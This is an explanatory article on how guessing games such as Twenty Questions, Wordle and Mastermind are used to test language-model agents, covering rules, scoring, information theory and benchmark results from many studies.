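# Twenty Questions, Wordle and Mastermind as tests of language-model agents

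## The three games and how language models play them

Twenty Questions, Wordle and Mastermind are guessing games for two players. One player, the answerer, holds a secret, which may be an object, a five-letter word or a row of coloured pegs. The other, the guesser, has a limited number of turns to find it and learns a little from each reply. Since about 2022, researchers have used these games and a few close relatives to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model under test nearly always plays the guesser. The answerer can be a short program, a second model or a person.

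Wordle and Mastermind appeal to testers mostly because it is easy to track what the guesser doesn't know. The answers still possible form a list, and a computer can work out how much each reply shortens it. Most of the work that people give to language models can't be measured this way. When a customer asks a model why a refrigerator is beeping, nobody can list every fault it might have, or prove afterwards which question the model should have asked first.

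### The rules

In Twenty Questions, the answerer thinks of a thing, a person or a place, and the guesser may ask up to twenty yes-or-no questions. The guesser wins by naming the answer before the questions run out, and each guess counts as a question. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) includes a game in which the hidden answer was a printer. The guesser first asked whether it was a living entity, and the reply "no" ruled out every animal, plant and person. The answerer in that paper could also reply "maybe", or "dunno" when the hidden answer was a celebrity. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows only yes and no, but its prompt includes the answer's category, so a guesser looking for gloves is told before its first question that the answer is an item of clothing.

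In Wordle the guesser has six attempts to find a five-letter word, and each attempt must itself be a word. The reply colours each letter of the guess green if the answer has that letter in that place, yellow if the answer has it somewhere else, and grey if the answer doesn't have it. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the answer is APPLE and the guess is ALONE. A and E come back green, L yellow, and O and N grey.

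Repeated letters need one more rule, which short descriptions of the game tend to leave out. The program marks the greens first. It then goes through the rest of the guess from left to right, colouring a letter yellow if the answer still has an unmatched copy of it and grey if not. Suppose the answer is APPLE again and the guess is PUPPY. The middle P is green. APPLE has one more P, so the first P of PUPPY is yellow and the last is grey, which here means only that APPLE has no third P. The Wordle prompt in *AgentGym* (2024), a collection of tasks for language models, defines its grey mark as meaning that the letter is not in the hidden word. If the program behind such a prompt follows the usual rule, a model that took this definition literally would now rule out every word with a P, including APPLE.

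In the board game Mastermind, the answerer sets a code of four pegs in a row, choosing from six colours with repeats allowed, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible codes. The answerer replies to each guess with a small black peg for each peg of the right colour in the right place, and a small white peg for each further peg whose colour belongs elsewhere in the code. For example, suppose the code is red, blue, blue, green and the guess is blue, blue, red, yellow. The guesser gets one black peg because the second peg matches exactly, and two white pegs because the first peg (blue) and the third (red) are the right colours in the wrong places.

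When colours repeat, a reliable way to count the marks is to take, for each colour, the smaller of its number in the code and its number in the guess, and add these up. Here that is 2 for blue and 1 for red, or 3 in all. Subtracting the black pegs leaves the white ones. The small pegs don't line up with the guess, so the guesser can't tell which of its pegs produced which mark. Text versions often use digits for colours. Tajwar and colleagues allow twelve guesses and draw four-digit codes from all 10,000 possibilities, far more than in the board game.

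Several relatives turn up in the same literature:

- Bulls and Cows is the pencil-and-paper ancestor of Mastermind. The code has four different digits, and the two counts go by the names of bulls (right place) and cows (wrong place).
- In Hangman the guesser proposes one letter at a time, sees every place where it occurs in the word, and may miss only so often.
- Guess My City is Twenty Questions without the yes-or-no restriction. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, show a guesser asking for the favourite traditional dish of the other player's home town. The reply is nasi goreng, and after one more question the guesser tries Jakarta and wins.
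- In Guess the Number the usual reply is "higher" or "lower". *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025) has a version with numbers up to 10,000 in which the reply is a distance, blurred by noise for the first five turns.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To get one to play a game, a researcher puts a loop around it:

1. A program picks the hidden answer and sends the model a prompt with the rules.
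2. The model writes an action, which is a question or a guess.
3. The program obtains the reply and adds both action and reply to the text.
4. The model reads the whole text again, rules included, and writes its next action.
5. The loop stops when the model has found the answer or has used up its turns, and the program computes a score.

In this literature, the agent is the model that chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. Tajwar and colleagues treat the environment as a black box that takes in a string and returns another. For Wordle and Mastermind, a few lines of code are enough. Twenty Questions needs an answerer that knows facts such as whether penguins fly, so the environment usually includes a second language model, and the quality of the replies depends on that model. The horizon is the number of turns the environment allows. Tajwar and colleagues set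 it at 20 for Twenty Questions and Guess My City, 12 for Mastermind and 6 for Wordle.

In this basic set-up, only the text carries over from one turn to the next. A model that ruled out O and N three guesses ago has to find that fact in the transcript and combine it with everything since. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* identifies this as the difference between its two games. In Wordle, every new guess has to satisfy all the constraints so far, while in its number game, a single reply gives the exact distance once the noise has gone.

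The loop leaves researchers with small decisions, such as how to present words, handle illegal moves and define a win, and these matter more than they seem to. Models read text in chunks called tokens, often whole words, and this is awkward in a game about letters. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore put spaces between the letters of each word so that most models read them one at a time. In clembench, a program called the Game Master checks every move, prompts the model again if, for example, a Wordle guess has six letters, and abandons the game if the model keeps getting the form wrong. This gives two figures for each model, the share of games it played to the end and how well it played those. Zhang and colleagues count a win as soon as the exact answer appears anywhere in the guesser's message, and near the end of the game they add a line telling the model that it must guess now.

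The score itself varies too. The plainest is the win rate, the share of games in which the guesser finds the answer within the horizon. Most studies also reward speed, each in its own way. Zhang and colleagues give a loss 0 and a win on turn *T*

1 − 0.02 × max(*T* − 5, 0),

so a win within five turns earns 1 and a win on the twentieth still earns 0.70. Chalamalasetti and colleagues divide 100 by the number of guesses. A win on the fourth turn gets full marks under the first formula and 25 out of 100 under the second. Abdulhai and colleagues subtract a point for every question or guess that misses.

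### What a reply is worth

Some questions are better than others, and information theory has a unit for how much. Take eight animals: dog, horse, whale, bat, eagle, penguin, salmon, frog. The answerer has picked one at random. These eight are the answer space, the set of everything the hidden answer could be. The guesser's uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each animal and the sum runs over all of them. For *N* equally likely answers this comes to log₂ *N*, so here it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

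The question "Is it a mammal?" splits the eight animals into two groups of four. Either answer leaves four animals, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This 1-bit drop is the information gain.

"Is it the penguin?" splits them into one and seven. A yes settles the game and is worth all 3 bits, but it comes only one time in eight. A no leaves seven animals and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, a gain of about 0.19. The guesser has to choose its question before it knows the reply, so the figure to compare is the average over both replies, weighted by how likely each one is. This is the expected information gain:

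(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits.

The mammal question gives nearly twice as much information. "Is it alive?" would give none, since the answer is yes for all eight animals. The arithmetic assumes the replies are true and all the animals are equally likely. If the answerer is more likely to choose a penguin, the formula for *H* still holds with the new probabilities, but log₂ *N* no longer applies.

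The consistent set is the set of answers that fit every reply so far. After a no to the mammal question, it contains eagle, penguin, salmon and frog. The set is harder to work out in Wordle. If ALONE comes back green, yellow, grey, grey, green, the set contains the words that begin with A, end in E, have an L outside second place and contain neither O nor N. APPLE, AMPLE, AISLE and AGILE all fit, but ANGLE doesn't because it contains an N. A program maintains the set by filtering the word list after each reply. A language model without such a program has to reconstruct the set from the transcript or play without it.

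### How the games became tests

Wordle entered this research as a way to test training methods. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) wanted to show that a model could learn to pursue a goal over several turns through offline reinforcement learning, which here meant training only on recorded games and playing no new ones. They said that language research had few tasks for this that were easy to configure and could be scored reliably, and they proposed Wordle as one. Part of their data came from 214,930 games that people had shared on Twitter. The tweets show only the coloured squares, so the researchers filled in words that would have produced them.

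On a list of 200 words, the trained player averaged 2.13 wrong guesses per game, compared with 1.75 for a script that always picked the word with the highest expected information gain. For Wordle, the network started from random weights and a vocabulary of the 26 letters and the feedback colours, so it had no prior exposure to English. The result is therefore good evidence about the training method, but no evidence about how a language model's prior knowledge affects its play.

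LMRL Gym, which came partly from the same people at Berkeley, has eight tasks, including Wordle with 400 possible words, Twenty Questions with 158 possible objects and Guess My City with 100 possible cities. Abdulhai and colleagues say they meant it to compare training algorithms, not to measure how well models talk to people.

Other researchers in 2023 used the games to test finished models. Zhang and colleagues at Apple used Twenty Questions as a stand-in for the task of an assistant that faces a vague request and has to ask what the user wants. GPT-4, the best model they tried, won 31% of its games when the answer was a common thing and 50% when it was a celebrity. The clembench group at Potsdam argued that games have an advantage over fixed exams because a tester can always set a new instance, even though the model may well have read about a game like Wordle in training.

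GPT-4 averaged 3.67 out of 100 in clembench's plain Wordle according to the table of results, though the text gives 4.56. The table's average and spread are exactly what five wins in 30 games would give, with two on the fourth guess and three on the fifth. Winning one game in six is poor play, but it is not the total failure that an average of 3.67 seems to show. These results are now several generations of models old, but they are still hard to interpret.

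By 2025 the games were available in shared suites, so researchers could run them without building their own versions. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of clembench with 14 text games and 817 instances, and a public leaderboard going back to 2023. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes Twenty Questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Hangman and Guess the Number among its single-player games. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) adapts games from TextArena for training as well as testing. Its interface has two main commands, both taken from an older reinforcement-learning toolkit. "Reset" starts a new game, and "step" submits an action and returns the reply, the reward and whether the game has ended.

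TextArena also labels each game with the skills it is supposed to exercise, though these labels are the designers' judgement rather than findings. Twenty Questions is labelled with theory of mind (working out what another mind knows or intends) and uncertainty estimation, and Wordle with pattern recognition and memory recall. Wordle's labels omit uncertainty, although in both games the guesser must choose what to ask next to find a hidden answer among the answers consistent with the replies so far.

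GPT-4's scores vary widely between games and between studies. In LMRL Gym, on a scale where the average game in the training data counts as 50, it scored 95.7 at Twenty Questions and 15.4 at Wordle. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a score of only 31% for GPT-4 at a game also called Twenty Questions. The two studies used different units and different lists of objects. In LMRL Gym, GPT-4 also had example games in its prompt, and Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that it did well at Twenty Questions because GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had generated the conversations on which they trained the answerer.

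To interpret a model's score in one of these games, we first need to know how many answers were possible, what form the replies took, and how many turns the guesser had. The tester sets all three before the first move.

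## The answer space: how many answers there are and whether the player can list them

Entropy lets us compare the sizes of the three games' answer spaces. The Mastermind board game has 1,296 possible codes, or 10.3 bits. The original Wordle had 2,315 possible answers, or 11.2 bits, and a Twenty Questions list of 1,000 objects has 10.0 bits. The largest and smallest differ by 1.2 bits, slightly more than one good yes-or-no question can provide.

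Researchers vary these sizes without renaming the games. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) and *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) both use Mastermind codes of three different digits from 1 to 6, which allows 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 codes. *Skill-Pro* (2026) uses four different digits from the same six. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses seven pegs in six colours.

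| Answer space | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The world's 40 largest cities | 40 | 5.3 |
| Mastermind, 3 different digits out of 6 | 120 | 6.9 |
| Twenty Questions in LMRL Gym | 158 | 7.3 |
| Mastermind, 4 different digits out of 6 | 360 | 8.5 |
| Twenty Questions, 1,000 objects | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Mastermind, the board game | 1,296 | 10.3 |
| Wordle, original answer list | 2,315 | 11.2 |
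| Bulls and Cows, 4 different digits out of 10 | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| Mastermind, 7 pegs in 6 colours | 279,936 | 18.1 |
| Mastermind, 7 pegs in 9 colours | 4,782,969 | 22.2 |

The number of possible answers matters a good deal within one game, but it doesn't explain why the games differ. Zhang and colleagues used two sets of answers for Twenty Questions, things and celebrities, each with 500 entries (9.0 bits). GPT-4 did far better with the celebrities, even though it had the same number of turns and the same model answered its questions.

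Even in Mastermind, the effect of the size of the answer space depends on the feedback. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), search programs looked for the colours of three pegs, with between 9 and 60 possible peg-colour pairs. A program that proposed pairs blindly succeeded every time with 9 pairs and 74% of the time with 60. Another program, whose feedback helped it identify the pair it needed, succeeded at least 99% of the time at every size.

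### Codes, words and objects

It helps more to ask whether the guesser could write out the list of possible answers.

In Mastermind the player can list every possible answer, because the prompt gives the rule that generates them. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) writes the game as GN(*a*, *b*), where the code consists of *a* different symbols chosen from *b*. The player needs no knowledge of the world. It has to work out which codes still fit the feedback and which guess would best separate them, so the game tests calculation.

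A rule doesn't always make the possible answers easy to list, though. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) includes Nerdle, where the hidden answer is a correct equation of exactly 15 characters, such as 10002\*3+6=30012. Checking whether a string qualifies takes seconds, but listing every valid string requires a computer.

A Wordle player knows the answer space only roughly. Any fluent reader knows thousands of five-letter words but not which of them are on the answer list. The original program accepted about 13,000 words as guesses, or 13.7 bits, so a player who took them all to be possible answers would start with 2.5 bits more uncertainty than one who knew the answer list. Vocabulary matters as well as calculation, because a guesser can draw every correct conclusion from the colours and still lose if it can't think of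 a word that fits. Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Wordle* leaderboard lists spelling and common word structures, along with memory and planning, among the things that success depends on.

Twenty Questions in its usual form has an open answer space. The guesser has no list of possible answers and couldn't write one, so it has to rely on its own idea of what people might think of. Zhang and colleagues studied this by asking GPT-4 for its five best guesses before each question. In one game the answer was a guitar. The answerer had said that the object could be held in one hand, which is only loosely true of a guitar, and for several turns GPT-4 listed things like pens, keys, mugs and decks of cards. On turn 11 it asked whether the object had to do with music, and the yes ruled out all five guesses. Guitar first appeared on the list at turn 14, and the model won on turn 15.

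So for most of that game, the right answer wasn't among the model's leading candidates. It recovered by asking about a category it had neglected. A careful Mastermind player doesn't need such a question because they can't overlook a code.

An early result shows how much harder the game can be when the player doesn't have the list of answers. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) tested a model on 40 concepts, with ten questions for each. Six good yes-or-no questions would have been enough to tell all 40 apart (5.3 bits) if the model had known the list. The model found 11: apple, dinosaur, airplane, house, tree, shoes, car, cow, eat, love and beauty. The paper calls these the least abstract of the 40, but that doesn't seem to fit love and beauty, especially as the model missed television and train. It also missed "defenestrate", which few people would expect in the game.

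A tester can limit the possible answers by listing them in the prompt, which makes the game mostly a test of calculation rather than knowledge. The Twenty Questions prompt in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) names all 157 candidates and forbids questions about the letters of the answer. *Game of Thought* (2026) also shows every item. One of its prompts requires a question that splits the items into two groups whose sizes differ by at most one, while a more natural version bans questions such as how many words the item has. Without such bans, a guesser could repeatedly halve the list by asking whether the answer comes before a word such as "guitar" in the alphabet, without knowing what any of the objects are.

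Training can also teach a model the possible answers. In the Twenty Questions games by Abdulhai and colleagues, no prompt lists the 158 objects, but a model that plays enough games can learn them. This helps as long as later games use the same objects.

When no list of possible answers is available, the model can write a short one itself. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) does this for troubleshooting and medical diagnosis. It starts with five possibilities based on the problem description and revises them during the conversation. Success at troubleshooting rose from 17% with plain prompting to 29%. The method also calculates which question to ask, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the list. A success rate of 29% also suggests that the true fault was often missing from the list.

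### Common and rare answers

The bit counts in the table are correct only if every answer is equally likely. Mastermind programs ensure this by drawing the code at random. For words and objects, whether the answers are equally likely depends on who chooses them.

Take the eight animals again (dog, horse, whale, bat, eagle, penguin, salmon, frog), and suppose that the answerer picks the dog half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. The entropy falls from 3 bits to

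½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 14 ≈ 2.4 bits.

The best question changes as well. "Is it the dog?" now splits the probability evenly and gives one bit of information on average, while "Is it a mammal?" gives 0.86. Naming a single animal is now the best opening, though it was a poor one when all eight animals were equally likely.

This is fine as long as the guesser's expectations match the way the tester chose the answer, but often they don't. Testers tend to draw evenly from a list, while a model has learned from its training text which things people mention a lot. If a guesser initially gives an answer probability *q*, it needs log₂(1/*q*) bits of evidence to become sure of it. That is 9.0 bits for an answer with a probability of one in 500. If the guesser gives a yoga mat a probability of one in 100,000, it needs 16.6 bits, which takes most of a twenty-question game even if every question splits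 the remaining probability in half.

GPT-4 repeatedly failed to guess "yoga mat" in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Of the 30 things they examined closely, four were not guessed by any model, whereas each of 30 celebrities was guessed by at least one. Rarity also depends on the player. A much smaller model that they had trained on the game could guess "sunglasses", which GPT-4 consistently failed to do.

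*The Shared Word* (2026) measured the effect on Dutch word puzzles, in which a model gets several clues to one answer. Across 27 model conditions, the answer's frequency in Dutch predicted accuracy better than any other feature tested. The rank correlation was 0.45 (1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly), which leaves most of the difficulty unexplained. Clue length hardly mattered.

Wordle falls between the other two games. Its original answer list favours common words, so preferring familiar words helps a guesser. That preference becomes a handicap if a tester draws answers from all the words the program accepts.

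### From 16 codes to 4.8 million

Mastermind uses codes instead of words, so a tester can enlarge the answer space without resorting to rarer words. *MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, early 2025) tested models on answer spaces of several sizes. Each model played 100 games at each size, with 12 guesses per game, and the researchers prompted it to go through all the earlier replies step by step before guessing. If a model guessed the code on its first try, they discarded the game as luck and replayed it.

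Most of the models were open, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The last is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it replies. The table gives the win rates of six models. Its last row gives the calculated win rate for a player that ignores every reply but never repeats a guess.

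| Guesser | 16 codes | 125 codes | 1,296 codes | 16,807 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B (open) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4 14B (open) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Blind guessing | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

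The first column is nearly useless for judging the open models. With 16 codes and 12 guesses, blind guessing without repeats wins 73% of the games not won on the first guess, which is exactly Qwen-2.5 7B's score. Llama did worse, presumably because it repeated guesses or broke the format. From 125 codes upwards, luck matters little and the scores start to reflect how well the models play.

GPT-4o then drops from 0.77 to 0.02 over two steps, while o3-mini goes from 0.86 to 0.92, a rise small enough to be chance in samples of 100 games. Golde and colleagues had to use much larger answer spaces before o3-mini struggled. It won 60% of games with six pegs and eight colours (262,144 codes) and 29% with seven pegs and nine colours (4.8 million).

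The number of codes may not be the only cause of that fall, because longer codes also give the guesser more positions to track, and the limit stayed at 12 guesses throughout. But 22.2 bits over 12 guesses is under 1.9 bits per guess, and a Mastermind reply can carry more than that. Enough information was available, so the losses come from how o3-mini chose its guesses or interpreted the replies.

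In a second test in the same paper, an algorithm by the computer scientist Donald Knuth chose the guesses instead of the model. It played games until exactly one code fitted all the replies, which produced over 30,000 positions. The model saw the guesses and replies and had one attempt to name the code. Since only one answer was possible, 0 bits of information remained to be found.

A sample game in *Skill-Pro* shows what such a position asks of a player. The code has four different digits from 1 to 6.

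1. 1234 gets no black pegs and two white. Two of the digits 1 to 4 are in the code, so the other two must be 5 and 6.
2. 5612 gets one black and two white. The 5 and 6 account for two of the three marks, so the code has either 1 or 2, and therefore either 3 or 4.
3. 3624 gets one black and one white. The 6 is one mark and whichever of 3 and 4 is in the code is the other. That leaves no mark for the 2, so the 1 is in.
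4. 1356 gets one black and three white, so these are the four digits.

The replies also determine the order. If 6 were second, it would account for the only black peg in both the second and the third reply, so neither 5 nor 3 could come first. The first reply rules out 1 in first place, so no digit could go there. Therefore 6 isn't second, the black peg in the third reply must be for the 3 in first place, and the one in the second reply must be for the 1 in third place. That leaves 3516. The model in the sample game went on to guess 2356 and 3216.

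In the test by Golde and colleagues, o3-mini solved 99% or more of these positions at all three sizes, from 16 codes to 1,296. From the smallest size to the largest, GPT-4o solved 62%, 14% and 3%, and Phi-4 solved 50%, 12% and 3%. At 1,296 codes, GPT-4o won a third of its full games but could almost never name the one remaining code on demand. A full game allows several wrong guesses after the answer has become certain. The researchers checked this by counting how often a model in a full game named the code at the first opportunity once only one was left. At 1,296 codes, GPT-4o did so 9% of the time and o3-mini 78%.

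Except for o3-mini, models that did well with one reply almost always failed when they had to combine four. For the ordinary models of early 2025, a large answer space was hard mainly because narrowing it down takes more replies, and each reply has to be checked against the others.

In a multiple-choice version, the model wrote no reasoning, and the researchers counted the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as its answer. When the wrong options were random codes, accuracy oddly rose with the size of the game, from 44% to 67% for Phi-4. Longer random codes probably look less like the clues, so a model can reject them on that basis. When the wrong options differed from the answer by a single peg, the 67% fell to 61%.

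Golde and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much Mastermind was in the models' training data, and they tested no people. Prior exposure is a small concern for the largest games, since nobody has published transcripts for millions of codes. The bigger limitation now is that the models are old.

Later work on similar tasks only partly fills the gap. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 of the 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit, allowing 25 guesses for each. GPT-4o found 35% of them, about the same share as it had found with a quarter as many possible codes and half as many guesses. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of grid puzzle in which all the clues are visible from the start, as in the deduction test. GPT-5 solved 83.8% at the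 smallest size and 69.5%, 58.1% and 5.7% as the puzzles grew. Reasoning models could therefore handle larger problems than earlier models, but their performance still collapsed when the problems grew large enough. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so its results are weak evidence of the size at which they would collapse.

### Forty cities, with and without the list

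To test whether it matters that the guesser knows the list, an experiment has to keep the possible answers the same and either show or hide the list. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira ran one in January 2026 (*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*). The hidden answer was one of the world's 40 most populous cities, and the guesser could ask up to 30 yes-or-no questions. Each condition had 120 games, three for each city.

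In one condition the guesser saw the candidate cities, arranged by region, country and state, and in the other it saw only the conversation. A second model answered the questions, and a third, which the paper calls the pruner, removed cities after each reply. Both were Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers also compared guessers with and without written reasoning.

| Guesser | Reasoning | List shown: win rate | Turns | List hidden: win rate | Turns |
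|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | off | 1.00 | 9.3 | 0.81 | 18.7 |
| The same, trained on games by Tajwar and colleagues | off | 1.00 | 9.6 | 0.78 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.77 | 16.0 | 0.08 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 1.00 | 8.9 | 0.94 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | off | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.10 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | on | 1.00 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 14.9 |

Identifying one of forty equally likely cities takes 5.3 bits of information, and a yes-or-no reply gives at most one bit on average. Since the guesser must also name the city, the lowest possible average is 5.8 turns. Qwen3-30B Thinking played well when it could see the list, averaging 7.1 turns, but needed more than twice as many when the list was hidden.

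It would be unfair to judge those 14.9 turns against 5.3 bits, because that figure assumes the guesser knows what the tester knows, that there are only 40 possible cities. The prompt identifies the answer as a city but doesn't mention the limit of 40. A guesser that thinks 10,000 cities are possible faces 13.3 bits, and 15 turns would then be respectable.

Pedrozo and colleagues gave the guesser the current list on every turn, with the pruner's deletions already made, so it didn't have to remember the replies or work out what they implied. Part of the gap between the two conditions must come from this help, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A third condition, with the original 40 cities printed once and never updated, would have separated the effect of this help from the effect of seeing the candidates.

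Without reasoning, the Qwen models had win rates of only 0.08 and 0.10. At least for the 8B model, it is doubtful that bad questions were the cause. By the pruner's count, its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which typically leaves one or two cities, but the model didn't name them. It couldn't know that so few were left, and its prompt told it to avoid questions that reveal the specific target. A model that took this rule literally would never have tried a city's name. Even with reasoning on, when the pruner got down to a single city in every game, the same model lost about seven games out of 120.

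Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B from 0.08 to 0.94. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model is otherwise the same, whereas the two 30B guessers are separately trained versions. Reasoning clearly helped, but it is less clear whether it did so by producing better questions or by getting the model to name a city, as the task required.

Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions that the models considered in their reasoning and calculated how much information each would have gained. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered nearly ten questions per turn and chose the best one 19% of the time. The larger model considered fewer than eight and chose the best 25% of the time. "Best" here means best given the true answer. With the list shown, the larger model's best candidates averaged 1.4 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can be expected to yield. Under this measure,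 a lucky guess at the right city is the ideal question, so a player that sensibly chose to split the candidates evenly instead is counted as having missed it.

The answerer and the pruner are also weak points, and the paper gives no error rate for either. The researchers chose very large cities so that a small model would know the facts, and the perfect win rates with the list shown suggest that mistakes seldom ruined a game. Mistakes are more likely to distort the information figures. If the pruner wrongly removes a city, the entropy falls and the guesser gets undeserved credit. If it cautiously keeps a city that a reply has excluded, a good question scores too low.

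## Replies: how much each one tells and how hard it is to use

A reply in Twenty Questions is yes or no, sometimes with a third value such as "maybe". Four-peg Mastermind has 14 possible replies. The black and white marks can add up to anything from 0 to 4, which gives 15 combinations, but three black and one white is impossible. If three pegs are in the right place, only one position is left, so the fourth can't be the right colour in the wrong place. In Wordle, each of the five letters can be green, yellow or grey, which gives 3⁵ = 243 patterns. The five patterns with four greens and a yellow are impossible for the same reason, which leaves 238.

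A reply carries the most information when all its possible values are equally likely. The ceiling is therefore log₂ of the number of values.

| Game | Possible replies | Most bits per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, yes or no | 2 | 1.0 |
| Twenty Questions with "maybe" | 3 | 1.6 |
| Mastermind, the board game | 14 | 3.8 |
| Wordle | 238 | 7.9 |

In LMRL Gym, GPT-4 did far better at Twenty Questions than at Wordle, even though Wordle would be the easiest of the three games if only the amount of information in the replies mattered. The guesser can't use a reply until it has worked out which answers the reply rules out, and this is much harder with some forms of reply than with others.

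### One guess, two kinds of reply

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* explains the rules of Mastermind with the secret 1-2-3 and the guess 1-3-4. If a code must have three different digits from 1 to 6, there are 120 possible codes (6.9 bits). The answerer replies with one black mark, for the 1, and one white, for the 3. With Wordle's colours, the 1 would be green, the 3 yellow and the 4 grey.

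A guesser who sees the colours can work through them one at a time. The 1 is in first place. The 3 is in the code but not in second place, and first place is taken, so the 3 is third. The 4 is not in the code. The middle digit must therefore be 2, 5 or 6, which leaves three possible codes.

A guesser that sees only the counts knows that two of the digits 1, 3 and 4 are in the code and that one of those two is in the right place, but not which two or which one. That leaves six cases, and in each the remaining digit can be 2, 5 or 6.

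| Digits in the code | Digit in the right place | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 _ 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | _ 3 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 4 _ |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | _ 1 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 3 _ |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 _ 4 |

That makes 18 codes. The counts give 2.7 bits of information and the colours give 5.3. The gap is larger than average for this secret. Averaged over all 120 secrets, the same guess yields 2.6 bits with counts and 4.2 with colours. Colours can never yield less than counts, because adding up the greens and yellows gives the counts.

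The difference in work grows with the next guess. If that guess is 1-4-2, the counts are again one black and one white, and the guesser has to test this reply against all six cases. Two codes survive, 1-2-3 and 4-3-2. They differ in every place, so the guesser has gained 5.9 of the 6.9 bits but still doesn't know which digit goes in any place. With colours, the 2 comes back yellow, so it is in the code and must go in the middle, the only place still open.

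A program filters 120 codes equally fast in either game, but a language model working in text has more trouble with counts. It can turn the colours into a few written facts that stay true for the rest of the game, whereas the counts leave it with a list of alternatives to carry forward and check against each later reply. Golde and colleagues used counts in their deduction test, in which most models handled one reply but failed with four.

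### The same contrast in mathematics

Li and Zhu (2022), in *Playing Mastermind with Wordle's Feedback*, study Mastermind with Wordle's coloured replies and otherwise unchanged rules. They call this version Clear Mastermind. The guesser can play a row entirely of the first colour, then a row of the second, and so on. Each reply shows every place that holds that colour. With *k* colours, the guesser knows the whole code after *k* − 1 guesses and wins by guess *k*, however many places the code has. Li and Zhu proved that no strategy can guarantee a faster win when there are at least as many places as colours.

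For Mastermind with four places and six colours, a computer search found that four guesses are always enough with Wordle-style replies. Knuth had shown that five are enough with the usual counts. The saving is only one guess, despite the difference in bits, because these are worst-case guarantees and the worst replies are much the same in both games. A row of greys gives no more information than a reply with no marks.

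Hamkins (2022), in *Infinite Wordle and the Mastermind numbers*, had already found a similar limit for games in which only certain words or equations are legal. Nerdle, the equation game, uses 15 symbols, and he proved that the guesser can always win within 15 guesses, however long the equation is. The guesser keeps every green symbol and fills each other place with a symbol not yet tried there. Such a legal guess always exists, because the hidden equation is one. Finding one may be hard, though. Li and Zhu cite a proof that Wordle is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every word list.

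Hamkins also considered infinitely long codes with infinitely many symbols. If the replies are colours, the guesser can fix a list of guesses in advance, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that always determines the code. With counts as replies, the guesser needs an uncountable set of guesses, which is too large to number this way.

An exact answer is available for a simpler game. In *Permutation Wordle* (2026), Kutin, Smithline and Vatter let the secret be the numbers 1 to *n* in some order. The guesser knows which numbers occur, so yellow and grey carry no news and the reply only has to show which places are right. Their strategy keeps the right numbers where they are and moves each wrong one to the next open place on its right, with the last going round to the front. If the secret is 3-1-2-5-4, the game goes like this:

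1. 1-2-3-4-5 has nothing in the right place, so every number moves along.
2. 5-1-2-3-4 has the 1, 2 and 4 right. Only the 5 and 3 are wrong, and they change places.
3. 3-1-2-5-4 is the secret.

This takes (*n* + 1)/2 guesses on average and at most *n*. Kutin and colleagues proved that no other strategy solves more secrets within any given number of guesses.

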